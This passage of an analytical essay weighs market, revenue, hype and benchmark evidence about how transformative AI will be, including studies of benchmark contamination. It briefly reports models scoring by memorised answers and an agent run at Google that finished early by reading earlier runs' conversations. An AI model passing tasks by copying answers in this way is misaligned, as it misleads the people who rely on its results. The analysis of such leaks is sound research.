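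Companies may also build because they fear losing their existing customers to a rival with better AI. Wachter and Wachter compare the build-out to a research race in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company then invests as if it will win, though they can't all win. Microsoft is still building even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said in a podcast interview that the industry will overbuild.

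Other companies may carry part of the risk. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance or supply their own chips. The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, has warned about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their customers, who use the money to buy the investors' products. Lu (2026) reports in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* that more than half of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies.

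The next table adds these motives to the $200 billion project one at a time. The amounts are invented.

| What the company takes into account | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $2 trillion from transformation | 200 ÷ 2,000 | 10% |
| Also $120 billion from ordinary products if transformation doesn't come | 80 ÷ 1,880 | 4.3% |
| Also $40 billion of existing business that it would otherwise lose | 40 ÷ 1,880 | 2.1% |
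| Also $30 billion from a supplier, which it repays only if transformation comes | 10 ÷ 1,850 | 0.5% |

If revenue from ordinary products covers the whole cost of a data center, building it is not evidence that the company believes AI will be transformative. But once a company has enough data centers for its ordinary products, those products can't justify building another. The last $100 billion of a very large budget is therefore better evidence of high expectations than the first $100 billion.

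Wachter and Wachter tried to work out how high those expectations are. They estimate that the five companies owned AI equipment worth about $620 billion before the boom, and that they will spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by this factor:

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

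The jump is large, but the sector made up only about 3% of the economy. By itself, the jump would add about five percentage points to US output by 2030. This is far more than cautious economists predict, but far less than *AI 2027* predicts. Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios with much faster growth, but these require further jumps in 2029 and 2030. They gave each jump a 50% chance to represent maximum uncertainty, rather than deriving that figure from the spending. So even if every buyer is sincere and well informed, the spending is better evidence for a very large AI industry than for superintelligence.

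AI spending may also reflect what a company believes about its customers more than what it believes about the technology. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 relies partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon can spend on the basis of those commitments without believing the two companies' forecasts, as long as it believes they will be able to pay.

### Bubbles in technologies that worked

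A bubble forms when investors pay more for assets than the eventual profits can justify. Because this depends on prices and profits, a bubble can form even around a technology that changes the world.

In 1885, railway stocks accounted for more than 80% of active trading on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Lu. After the panic of 1893, a third of American railways went bankrupt, more than 500 banks failed, and the economy fell into a four-year depression. But the railway network still grew from about 164,000 miles in 1890 to about 254,000 in 1916.

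The dot-com years followed a similar course. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2010. Someone who bought the index in March 2000 because they expected the internet to change the economy was right about the internet, but had lost most of their money by October 2002.

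Competition is one reason AI could be very useful and still lose investors money. Suppose AI gives its users benefits worth $1 trillion a year, but five suppliers with similar products cut their prices until they barely cover running costs. The users keep nearly all the benefit, and the investors never recover the cost of the data centers. Capability sceptics who infer from a bubble that AI is weak, and believers who infer from AI's power that investors will profit, both overlook this possibility.

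Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI spending will reach 2.4% of US output this year, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because some of the AI spending takes place abroad. The figure indicates how much investors could lose, but not how likely a loss is.

High spending is only modest evidence for fast transformation, because normal technologies have attracted it before. Suppose the probability of record capital spending is 0.9 if fast transformation is coming and 0.6 if the normal-technology view is right. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should raise their probability of fast transformation to 60%.

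### Evidence from interest rates

Technology companies are not the only investors with money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. They start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, after inflation, and *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption. *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and *σ* measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

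Real interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, which raises *ρ*, the rate at which they discount the future. Either expectation should therefore push rates up. The evidence from past growth is reasonably good. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth.

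In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same kind of evidence to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI.

However, investors would have to be nearly certain of 30% growth for the rate to reach 31%. Suppose they think growth might jump from 1% to 30% in ten years' time and stay there. If it does, they will be so rich that the payout from a safe bond will hardly matter to them, so almost all of the bond's value to them comes from the possibility that growth stays at 1%. If *p* is the probability of the jump, and *ρ* and *σ* have the same values as before, the real rate on a 30-year bond is roughly 2% − ln(1 − p) ÷ 30, unless *p* is very close to 1.

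| Probability of explosive growth | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | About 21% |

In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. That yield is very hard to reconcile with bond investors being nearly sure that growth will soon explode. It would be consistent with investors seeing a 20% chance of explosive growth if the yield would otherwise have been 2.0%, or no chance if it would have been 2.7% anyway. Nobody knows what it would otherwise have been, since government borrowing and other factors also affect it. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a large chance of rapid growth raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty makes people save more.

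Other objections question the link between growth and saving. Decker (2025) points out in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that AI could make future goods much better as well as more plentiful. A dollar might then buy more happiness later than it does now, so people would save more and rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods, or a strong concern with keeping up with other people, could break the link. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in either case.

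Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US yields fell around the time AI companies released new models and stayed lower for weeks. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates and finds average falls of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simple formula, that news should have raised yields.

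Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", because bond yields fell after AI model releases, which seemed to mean that investors expected less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. The 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, since the releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI.

Good news about AI could also lower yields, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Yields can therefore fall whether investors become more or less optimistic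 about AI. Rates are useful evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformation, but they don't show whether investors think the chance is one in five or zero.

### Revenue that looks both high and low

Unlike spending, which reflects what companies hope for, revenue shows what customers will already pay. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $60 billion a year. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, called such figures "crazy high" for a technology this young but "crazy low" for models as capable as their benchmark scores imply. He thought that obstacles to adoption and uneven abilities could explain the shortfall.

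Both comparisons are fair, so the revenue figure can support either view, depending on which comparison is used. The forecast in *AI 2027* is a better test because it was published in advance. It has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and in a reply to Newman its writers said that revenue had moved ahead of the forecast. Meeting that forecast is a success, but it doesn't confirm the scenario's account of 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research.

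Reports on OpenAI from late 2026 can also be read two ways. The Next Web reported that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal then reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

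A company whose revenue triples every year should grow by about 20% in two months. At that pace, OpenAI would have added about $10 billion to its annualized revenue in the two months when it reportedly added almost nothing. This is a marked slowdown, but over a short period, and customers may have moved to competitors. Google Cloud's growth suggests that demand for AI computing was still strong. Some of that demand comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and their demand is weaker evidence than purchases by customers such as insurers or hospitals.

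The definition of revenue also matters. In September, many news outlets reported a revenue figure of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios later reported that the figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The accounting difference is $20 billion, which is more than most disagreements about the trend.

### Slow gains and short-lived chips

The factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s could wait for the gains because motors last for decades, much longer than AI chips. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, which corresponds to a useful life of about four years. This table applies that rate to the delays people have proposed for AI's effect on productivity.

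| Delay before the gains arrive | Basis for the delay | Value left in $100 of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Low end of Messer's forecast for AI | $24 |
| 8 years | High end of Messer's forecast | $10 |
| 15 years | Computers | $1.34 |
| 40 years | Factory electrification | Less than a cent |

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so the table overstates the loss on a whole data center. But long-lived buildings bring risks too, because a company with a 30-year lease would have to fill the building with new chips about seven times.

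Because the equipment has a short life, it also has to earn a lot quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a real return of 15% a year. With the 25% loss of value, each dollar of equipment must therefore earn about 40 cents in its first year, after staff and electricity costs. That comes to about $300 billion on the $755 billion of spending they expected in 2026. Some of the spending supports older businesses that already make money, but $300 billion is still several times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in the spring.

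No one can consistently claim both that AI's gains will take fifteen years to reach the economy and that companies buying chips that last four years in 2026 are making a well-informed bet on those gains. *AI 2027* can reply that AI companies use the chips immediately for their own research, and that a better model remains valuable long after the chips used to build it have worn out. This reply is consistent, but it makes the bet depend on AI speeding up AI research, and it is far from clear that lenders to Oracle or Alphabet have agreed to that bet.

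Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on investors making money. If most of AI's gains take decades, today's equipment will be scrapped before they arrive, and its buyers will recover their costs only if early uses such as programming are profitable enough. Their view allows for large profits from those early uses, but large profits across ordinary industries by 2030 would be evidence against it.

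### Comparing the two explanations

The claim that buyers are well informed has some independent support. Managers of AI companies see unreleased models and know how much customers use the current ones. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests that insiders have grounds for optimism. But the companies in the spending table are mostly not the ones METR assessed, and their shareholders, who know less than managers but have their own money at stake, are less convinced. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% after its third-quarter results, which wiped out more than $500 billion of value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026).

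Circular financing, heavy borrowing and negative cash flow support the bubble explanation. The fund managers' survey adds less than it seems to, because the managers were reacting to the same spending and had no special knowledge of AI. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that, even after sharp cuts, more of them still held an unusually large share of technology stocks than an unusually small one.

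Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, so believers did not come up with their explanation after spending rose. People have also warned of an AI bubble for years, but a warning without a date can't be proved wrong. The survey does include a dated prediction, with 52% of the managers expecting at least one of the biggest builders to announce a cut in capex within six months, or by about mid-May 2027.

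A better test will come around 2028, when the equipment that companies bought in 2024 reaches the end of its useful life and they know what it earned. If they use profits from outside customers to replace it, the first purchases were probably sound. The bubble explanation becomes much stronger if they can replace it only with new loans or money from their suppliers.

Both sides find it hard to be consistent. A sceptic who trusts the bond market's low interest rates but dismisses high technology share prices as irrational has to explain why bond investors are better judges than share investors. A believer who trusts the companies' spending but thinks bond markets are wrong has to explain why the companies are better judges. Anyone who says that record capital spending isn't evidence about AI can't then treat a cut in that spending as proof that AI has failed.

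### What a crash would show

A crash would show that investors had expected higher or earlier profits than they got, but not why. AI might be weak, customers might be slow to adopt it, competition might have driven prices down, or lenders might have lost patience for reasons unrelated to AI.

Invented probabilities can again illustrate how much a crash should change someone's confidence in each view. Suppose a crash before 2030 has a probability of 0.3 if fast transformation is coming, 0.5 if AI is a normal technology and 0.8 if current AI is much weaker than it appears. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three views would, after a crash, assign 19% to fast transformation, 31% to normal technology and 50% to weak AI. That is a large change, but half the probability remains with views on which AI is very capable. The absence of a crash would be even weaker evidence for fast transformation,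 because investors can also profit from a normal technology.

Customers' behavior during the crash would be more informative. After 2000, internet use kept growing even as the companies that served those users went bankrupt. If AI use kept growing while share prices fell, the problem would most likely be the prices or the financing. If customers used less AI even as it became cheaper, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it is very capable.

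A crash could also change the future that people were trying to forecast. AI research needs enormous computing power, and companies pay for much of it with investors' money. If that money ran out in 2027, automated AI research might arrive years late even if *AI 2027* was right about what it would take to build it.

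## Hype and contaminated benchmarks as reasons to discount success

Impressive results are awkward for people who think AI is weaker than it appears, or that it will change the world slowly. They often discount such a result by arguing that the company that announced it had a reason to exaggerate, or that the model had already seen the answers during training. Each explanation has been right about some results and wrong about others, so it is hard to decide how much to discount a particular result.

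### When an announcement counts as evidence

An announcement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. A company that wants investors and customers may announce a breakthrough almost as readily when it has misjudged a result as when it has succeeded. The likelihood ratio is then only slightly above 1, so the announcement should change beliefs only slightly.

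Publishing the details raises the ratio, because outsiders can look for mistakes and a company that has made one risks embarrassment. If experts have looked and found no mistakes, the ratio is much higher, since few false claims pass that check. The table uses invented probabilities for someone who initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true.

| Kind of announcement | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence rises from 10% to |
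|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases no details | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 18% |
| The company releases enough for others to check | 0.9 | 0.15 | 6 | 40% |
| Outside experts have checked it and found no mistake | 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 95% |

Someone who distrusts all company announcements equally and gives each a ratio of 2 ends up at 18% in every row, which is reasonable for the first row but badly wrong for the last.

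A motive to exaggerate can make an announcement worthless as evidence, but it doesn't usually make the claim less likely than it was before the announcement. For example, the heads of AI companies have reasons to predict superintelligence within years whether or not they are right, and nobody can check the prediction yet. Their forecasts deserve little weight as evidence, but they are no reason to think that superintelligence is further away.

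### Two announcements about Erdős's problems

OpenAI made two announcements within eight months about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and only one was true. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, catalogues the problems on a website. According to Epoch AI, the site lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, and people now use them as an informal benchmark of AI's mathematical ability.

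In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the post disappeared, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Bloom still thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive.

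In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made about a problem from 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if someone places *n* points on a plane. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a carefully rescaled grid does slightly better:

number of pairs ≈ n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

Here *C* is a constant, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for every arrangement. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

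Erdős's construction treats the points of the grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Sawin explains that using any single number system only reproduces Erdős's result, so a mathematician who tried the natural generalization would have seen no reason to continue.

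According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Sellke and a colleague, Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof for OpenAI. OpenAI then showed it to outside mathematicians and published it in full. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine of the outside mathematicians, gives a shorter version that other specialists can check line by line. Bloom, who had corrected the October claim, called the new result surprising and impressive. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

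OpenAI had the same motive to exaggerate both times, and Sellke was involved both times. Readers who waited to hear from Bloom would have been right on both occasions, while those who trusted OpenAI would have been wrong in October and those who dismissed everything it said would have been wrong in May.

OpenAI solicited the mathematicians' paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. This is a reason for some caution about the praise, though it hardly affects the proof, which anyone with the right training can check. The paper does include reservations. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has offered proofs that turned out to be wrong. She also believes the experts who commented on the proof could have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. Bloom's surprise faded a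 little when he learned that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed powerful new ideas.

These arguments discount the importance of the result without disputing its truth. They also depend on hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample himself, warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Gowers expects AI to solve many problems soon that will be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". Leaked answers can't explain the disproof, since nobody had an answer to leak, and the same is true of the proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026.

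### The $916 operating system

The day before OpenAI announced the disproof, Google (2026) reported that a team of 93 AI agents running the model Gemini 3.5 Flash had built a working operating system from a single prompt. The job would have cost $916.92 at Google's usual prices, and the operating system could run a version of the game *Doom*.

In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined Google's announcement that week. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. It had not said what it counted as human help, or how many attempts had failed before the successful one. Computer science students often write simple operating systems, so plenty of examples are online, but Google reported no check for whether the agents had copied from them.

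Google wrote that its instructions ran to "many thousands of lines", and Rabanser and colleagues take this to describe the "single prompt". But the phrase comes from a passage about how Google organized the agents, so the request itself may have been short. Either way, the result depended on far more than a one-sentence request.

Google did volunteer that the system lacked some features and that an earlier run had finished suspiciously quickly because the agents were reading conversations from previous runs, a small case of a model seeing the answers. Google added safeguards and started again.

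In their examination of Google's experiment, Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that dismissing demonstrations of this kind "would be a mistake". They think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent evaluators to run similar experiments and publish enough detail for others to judge them.

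A discount tied to checkability applies to each part of an announcement separately. The next table does this for all three.

| Announcement | What outsiders could examine | What they could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | The papers GPT-5 had found | GPT-5 is good at finding little-known solutions, but it did not discover these |
| Google's operating system | A short video, the cost and Google's own account | Agents can keep working on some long tasks, but nobody outside Google knows how original or unaided the work was |
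| The unit distance conjecture | The whole proof | The conjecture is false and a model disproved it, but its failures on other problems are mostly unknown |

### How answers leak and how researchers detect it

Anyone with access to a model can repeat a benchmark test, so scores look easier to check than announcements. But an accurate score can still mislead if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers, or close copies, were in the model's training data. This happens easily because developers train models on text from the web and most benchmarks are public. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed because many of their tasks come from open-source projects, whose public files contain the solutions.

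A developer can also train a model on exercises that closely resemble a benchmark's questions but don't include them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". This practice can raise a model's score more than its general ability.

One way to detect both problems is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular test of school arithmetic, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. Other people who tried to pick out the new problem from a set of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than chance. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was not harder.

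Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that its developer had kept only that model's training data clean, so a strong enough model had probably learned to solve such problems whether or not it had seen the answers.

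Researchers can also reword or alter questions that models may know. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two Chinese models did much worse on 89 coding tasks after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Such changes may also make questions harder, so the drop in scores is a rough upper limit on how much familiarity with the original wording helped.

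The most direct evidence of contamination comes from models that recite a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four publicly available base models (models before their final training) a few test questions and let them keep writing. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval together with their reference solutions, and even copied a typing error. The paper then rescored all four models with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2, the highest of the four, to 68.6, the lowest.

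This recalculation is harsh because a model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. But it can also miss leaks, since a model may have learned from an answer without being able to recite it.

Another method compares a model's scores on questions from before its training with its scores on questions from after it. If leaked questions explain high scores, models should do better on the older ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, found no consistent advantage for older tasks of similar difficulty. *LongSocialBench* (2026) found none in questions about online discussions, although its older and newer discussions came from different websites. Some benchmarks keep replacing their questions with recent ones to limit leaks. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) adds that leaked data helps some models more than others, so the size of the effect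 in one model does not reliably predict its size in another.

Private tests offer more protection against leaks. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k secret at first, although they had to send the questions to AI companies to test those companies' models. Mistakes in the questions can matter as much as leaks, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

### Why OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark

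SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, had both leaks and mistakes. Companies used it widely to report progress in coding, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features it never asked for. These flaws made about 82 of the 500 problems nearly impossible to solve honestly, so a model that had never seen the answers would probably have scored no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

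GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled release notes in its written reasoning that mentioned a requirement missing from the problem statement. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. Memory may also have helped with ordinary problems, but OpenAI did not estimate the total effect.

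OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on another test, DeepSWE, and suggested that contamination might have inflated the higher score. But a weak model could also score zero if DeepSWE is much harder, and GPT-5.5 scored 70% on it.

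### How much of a score leaks can explain

| Study | What the researchers compared or counted | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | New arithmetic problems and old ones | Up to 8% lower on new problems, with little or no drop for the strongest models |
| *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | MMLU questions with copies or near-copies online | 13.8% of questions, with an estimated gain of 3 to 5.4 points |
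| The same | Reworded MMLU questions and the originals | 7 points lower on average, and 19.8 in law and ethics |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Altered coding tasks and the originals | 13.3 and 15.8 points lower |
| The same | Average scores with and without recited questions | 1.3, 1.5, 5.0 and 16.6 points lower |
| *FIRE-Bench* | Tasks from before and after training | No consistent difference |
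| *LongSocialBench* | Discussions from before and after training | 1.9 points higher on newer material for the leading closed models |
| OpenAI | Nearly impossible coding tasks that GPT-5.2 solved | 31 of 500, or 6.2 points |

Most of these effects are large enough to change which model leads a ranking but too small to make a weak model look strong. The exceptions are individual benchmarks that a model has largely memorized. Without the recited questions, for example, ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100 to less than 4. A sceptic who blames leaks for a particular score therefore needs evidence about that model and that test.

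When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. If leaks had added 16.6 points, the largest average effect in the table, about 50 points of the rise would remain. Tools may account for part of that. If they include web search, a model might also find the questions and answers online during the test.

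Contamination could explain most of the rise only if it were nearly as bad as ERNIE's on its worst benchmarks. Giving the same model new questions of the same difficulty would test this. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers. The refinement makes badly written questions a less likely explanation for high scores, but it doesn't rule out leaks.

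### From leaked answers to the wrong test

If a model does equally well on fresh questions, a sceptic can accept that its ability is real and argue instead that the test has poor construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of how well the model would do the job. If so, the model should do badly at the work even though its score holds up on new questions, whereas a score inflated by contamination should fall on new questions of the same kind.

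Evidence that a benchmark's answers did not leak is not evidence that the benchmark resembles a job, so a sceptic can reasonably switch from the first objection to the second. Jobs don't consist of answering exam questions that already have agreed answers. But a sceptic who makes this switch has conceded that the model can do the tasks on the test. A capability sceptic who said in 2025 that models only recite their training data must then give up part of that claim, even if the benchmark turns out to be a poor guide to work.

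Narayanan and Kapoor did not have to change their position to account for Claude Fable 5.2's score, because they had made their construct-validity claim a year earlier. The joint statement in Asterisk listed Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that might soon saturate, and the signatories thought that a single AI system might achieve this without special tuning for each test. In the same statement, Narayanan and Kapoor said that superhuman scores on SWE-bench would not mean that AI could start replacing software engineers.

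A benchmark score that both camps expected counts mainly against people who thought AI would stall. The two camps disagree about how much scores overstate practical usefulness, but neither put a number on that gap in the joint statement, so each can say that new evidence fits the gap it had in mind.

Researchers could measure the gap by comparing models' benchmark scores with how well they do real work. Suppose one model scores 50% on a coding benchmark and another scores 80%. If a software project's maintainers accept 20% of the first model's code and 25% of the second's, the higher score reflects little improvement in real work. If they instead accept 70% of the second model's code, the benchmark is a good guide to at least that part of the job.

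Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark meant to narrow the gap in this way. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects to test whether models produce code the projects would accept. The benchmark is harder for agents than DeepSWE, although its tasks need smaller code changes. Hong's finding that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee also suggests the gap was still wide in 2026. But METR's estimate that AI had greatly sped up research at Anthropic suggests the gap may be narrower for AI research than for other jobs.

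Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That is too long to wait for a test, and the prediction would hold even if AI took over most office work. Software engineering offers an earlier test. If employers handed most of their engineers' work to AI within two or three years of coding benchmarks saturating, and software quality held up, the claim that those benchmarks are a poor measure of ability to do the job would be wrong. If engineers still did most of the work five years after AI saturated the benchmarks, *AI 2027* would have underestimated the gap between benchmarks and the job, unless evidence showed that slow adoption was the cause.

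The claim becomes untestable if its defenders apply it to each new benchmark only after models have done well. They could avoid this by saying now which tests they would accept, such as FrontierCode, and what part of a job each one fairly measures. Critics who reject every test in advance should say what other evidence would persuade them.

### When each discount is justified

There is evidence of both hype and contamination apart from the results that people use them to explain. Weil's post did exaggerate, models do recite benchmarks, and researchers worried about leaks long before the 2026 scores. This evidence justifies suspicion of a new result, but it doesn't show how much of the result is real.

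Both explanations can also be tested. If an announcement is hype, outsiders who examine it should find that less was achieved than announced, as happened with the October claim but not with the unit distance proof. If a model's score comes from leaked answers, it should fall on new questions. A sceptic who still blames leaks after a model has passed a comparable private test needs to explain how that test's questions leaked.

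These discounts are hard to apply consistently. Sceptics who distrust AI companies often cite OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Verified. They have good reason to trust it more than a typical announcement, because OpenAI admitted a problem with its own model's score and published examples. But the same report found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions, so faulty tests caused some of the failures that sceptics had counted against AI. Believers who welcome that finding must also accept that some of the successes came from memorised solutions.

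## Reliability and checkable tasks as limits on what success shows

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled problems that had defeated mathematicians and computer scientists for decades, yet people still do most office work. The proofs were new, so leaked answers can't explain the systems' success. Anyone who expects gradual change therefore needs another explanation for why such able systems have replaced so few people.

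According to two explanations, the successes are real, but what follows from them is limited. One is that AI systems fail too often for people to trust them alone with a job. The other is that they excel only where somebody can check the answers, and checking is hard in much ordinary work.

OpenAI's accounts of its own research include both successes and failures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Both can be true, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail at a three-hour one. People at OpenAI still set the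 research priorities and judge the results.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one bad step ruins the job. If errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, then:

P(the whole job succeeds) = p^n

A 100-step job with a 99% success rate per step succeeds only about 37% of the time. Likewise, an agent that succeeds at a whole task 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time.

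This arithmetic is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. If it catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they do harm, the formula becomes:

P(the whole job succeeds) = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c))^n

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps at 99% each |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But an agent can fix only the mistakes it notices, and misreading a customer's request, unlike crashing a program, usually produces no error message.

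Errors can also be correlated across attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to the limit of its ability, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average was 50%, the same as if every attempt were a coin flip. With coin flips, though, retrying would raise the chance of at least one success on any task, including those GPT-5 always failed.

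| Eight attempts at one task | Every attempt is a coin flip | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All eight succeed | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least one succeeds | 99.6% | 67% |

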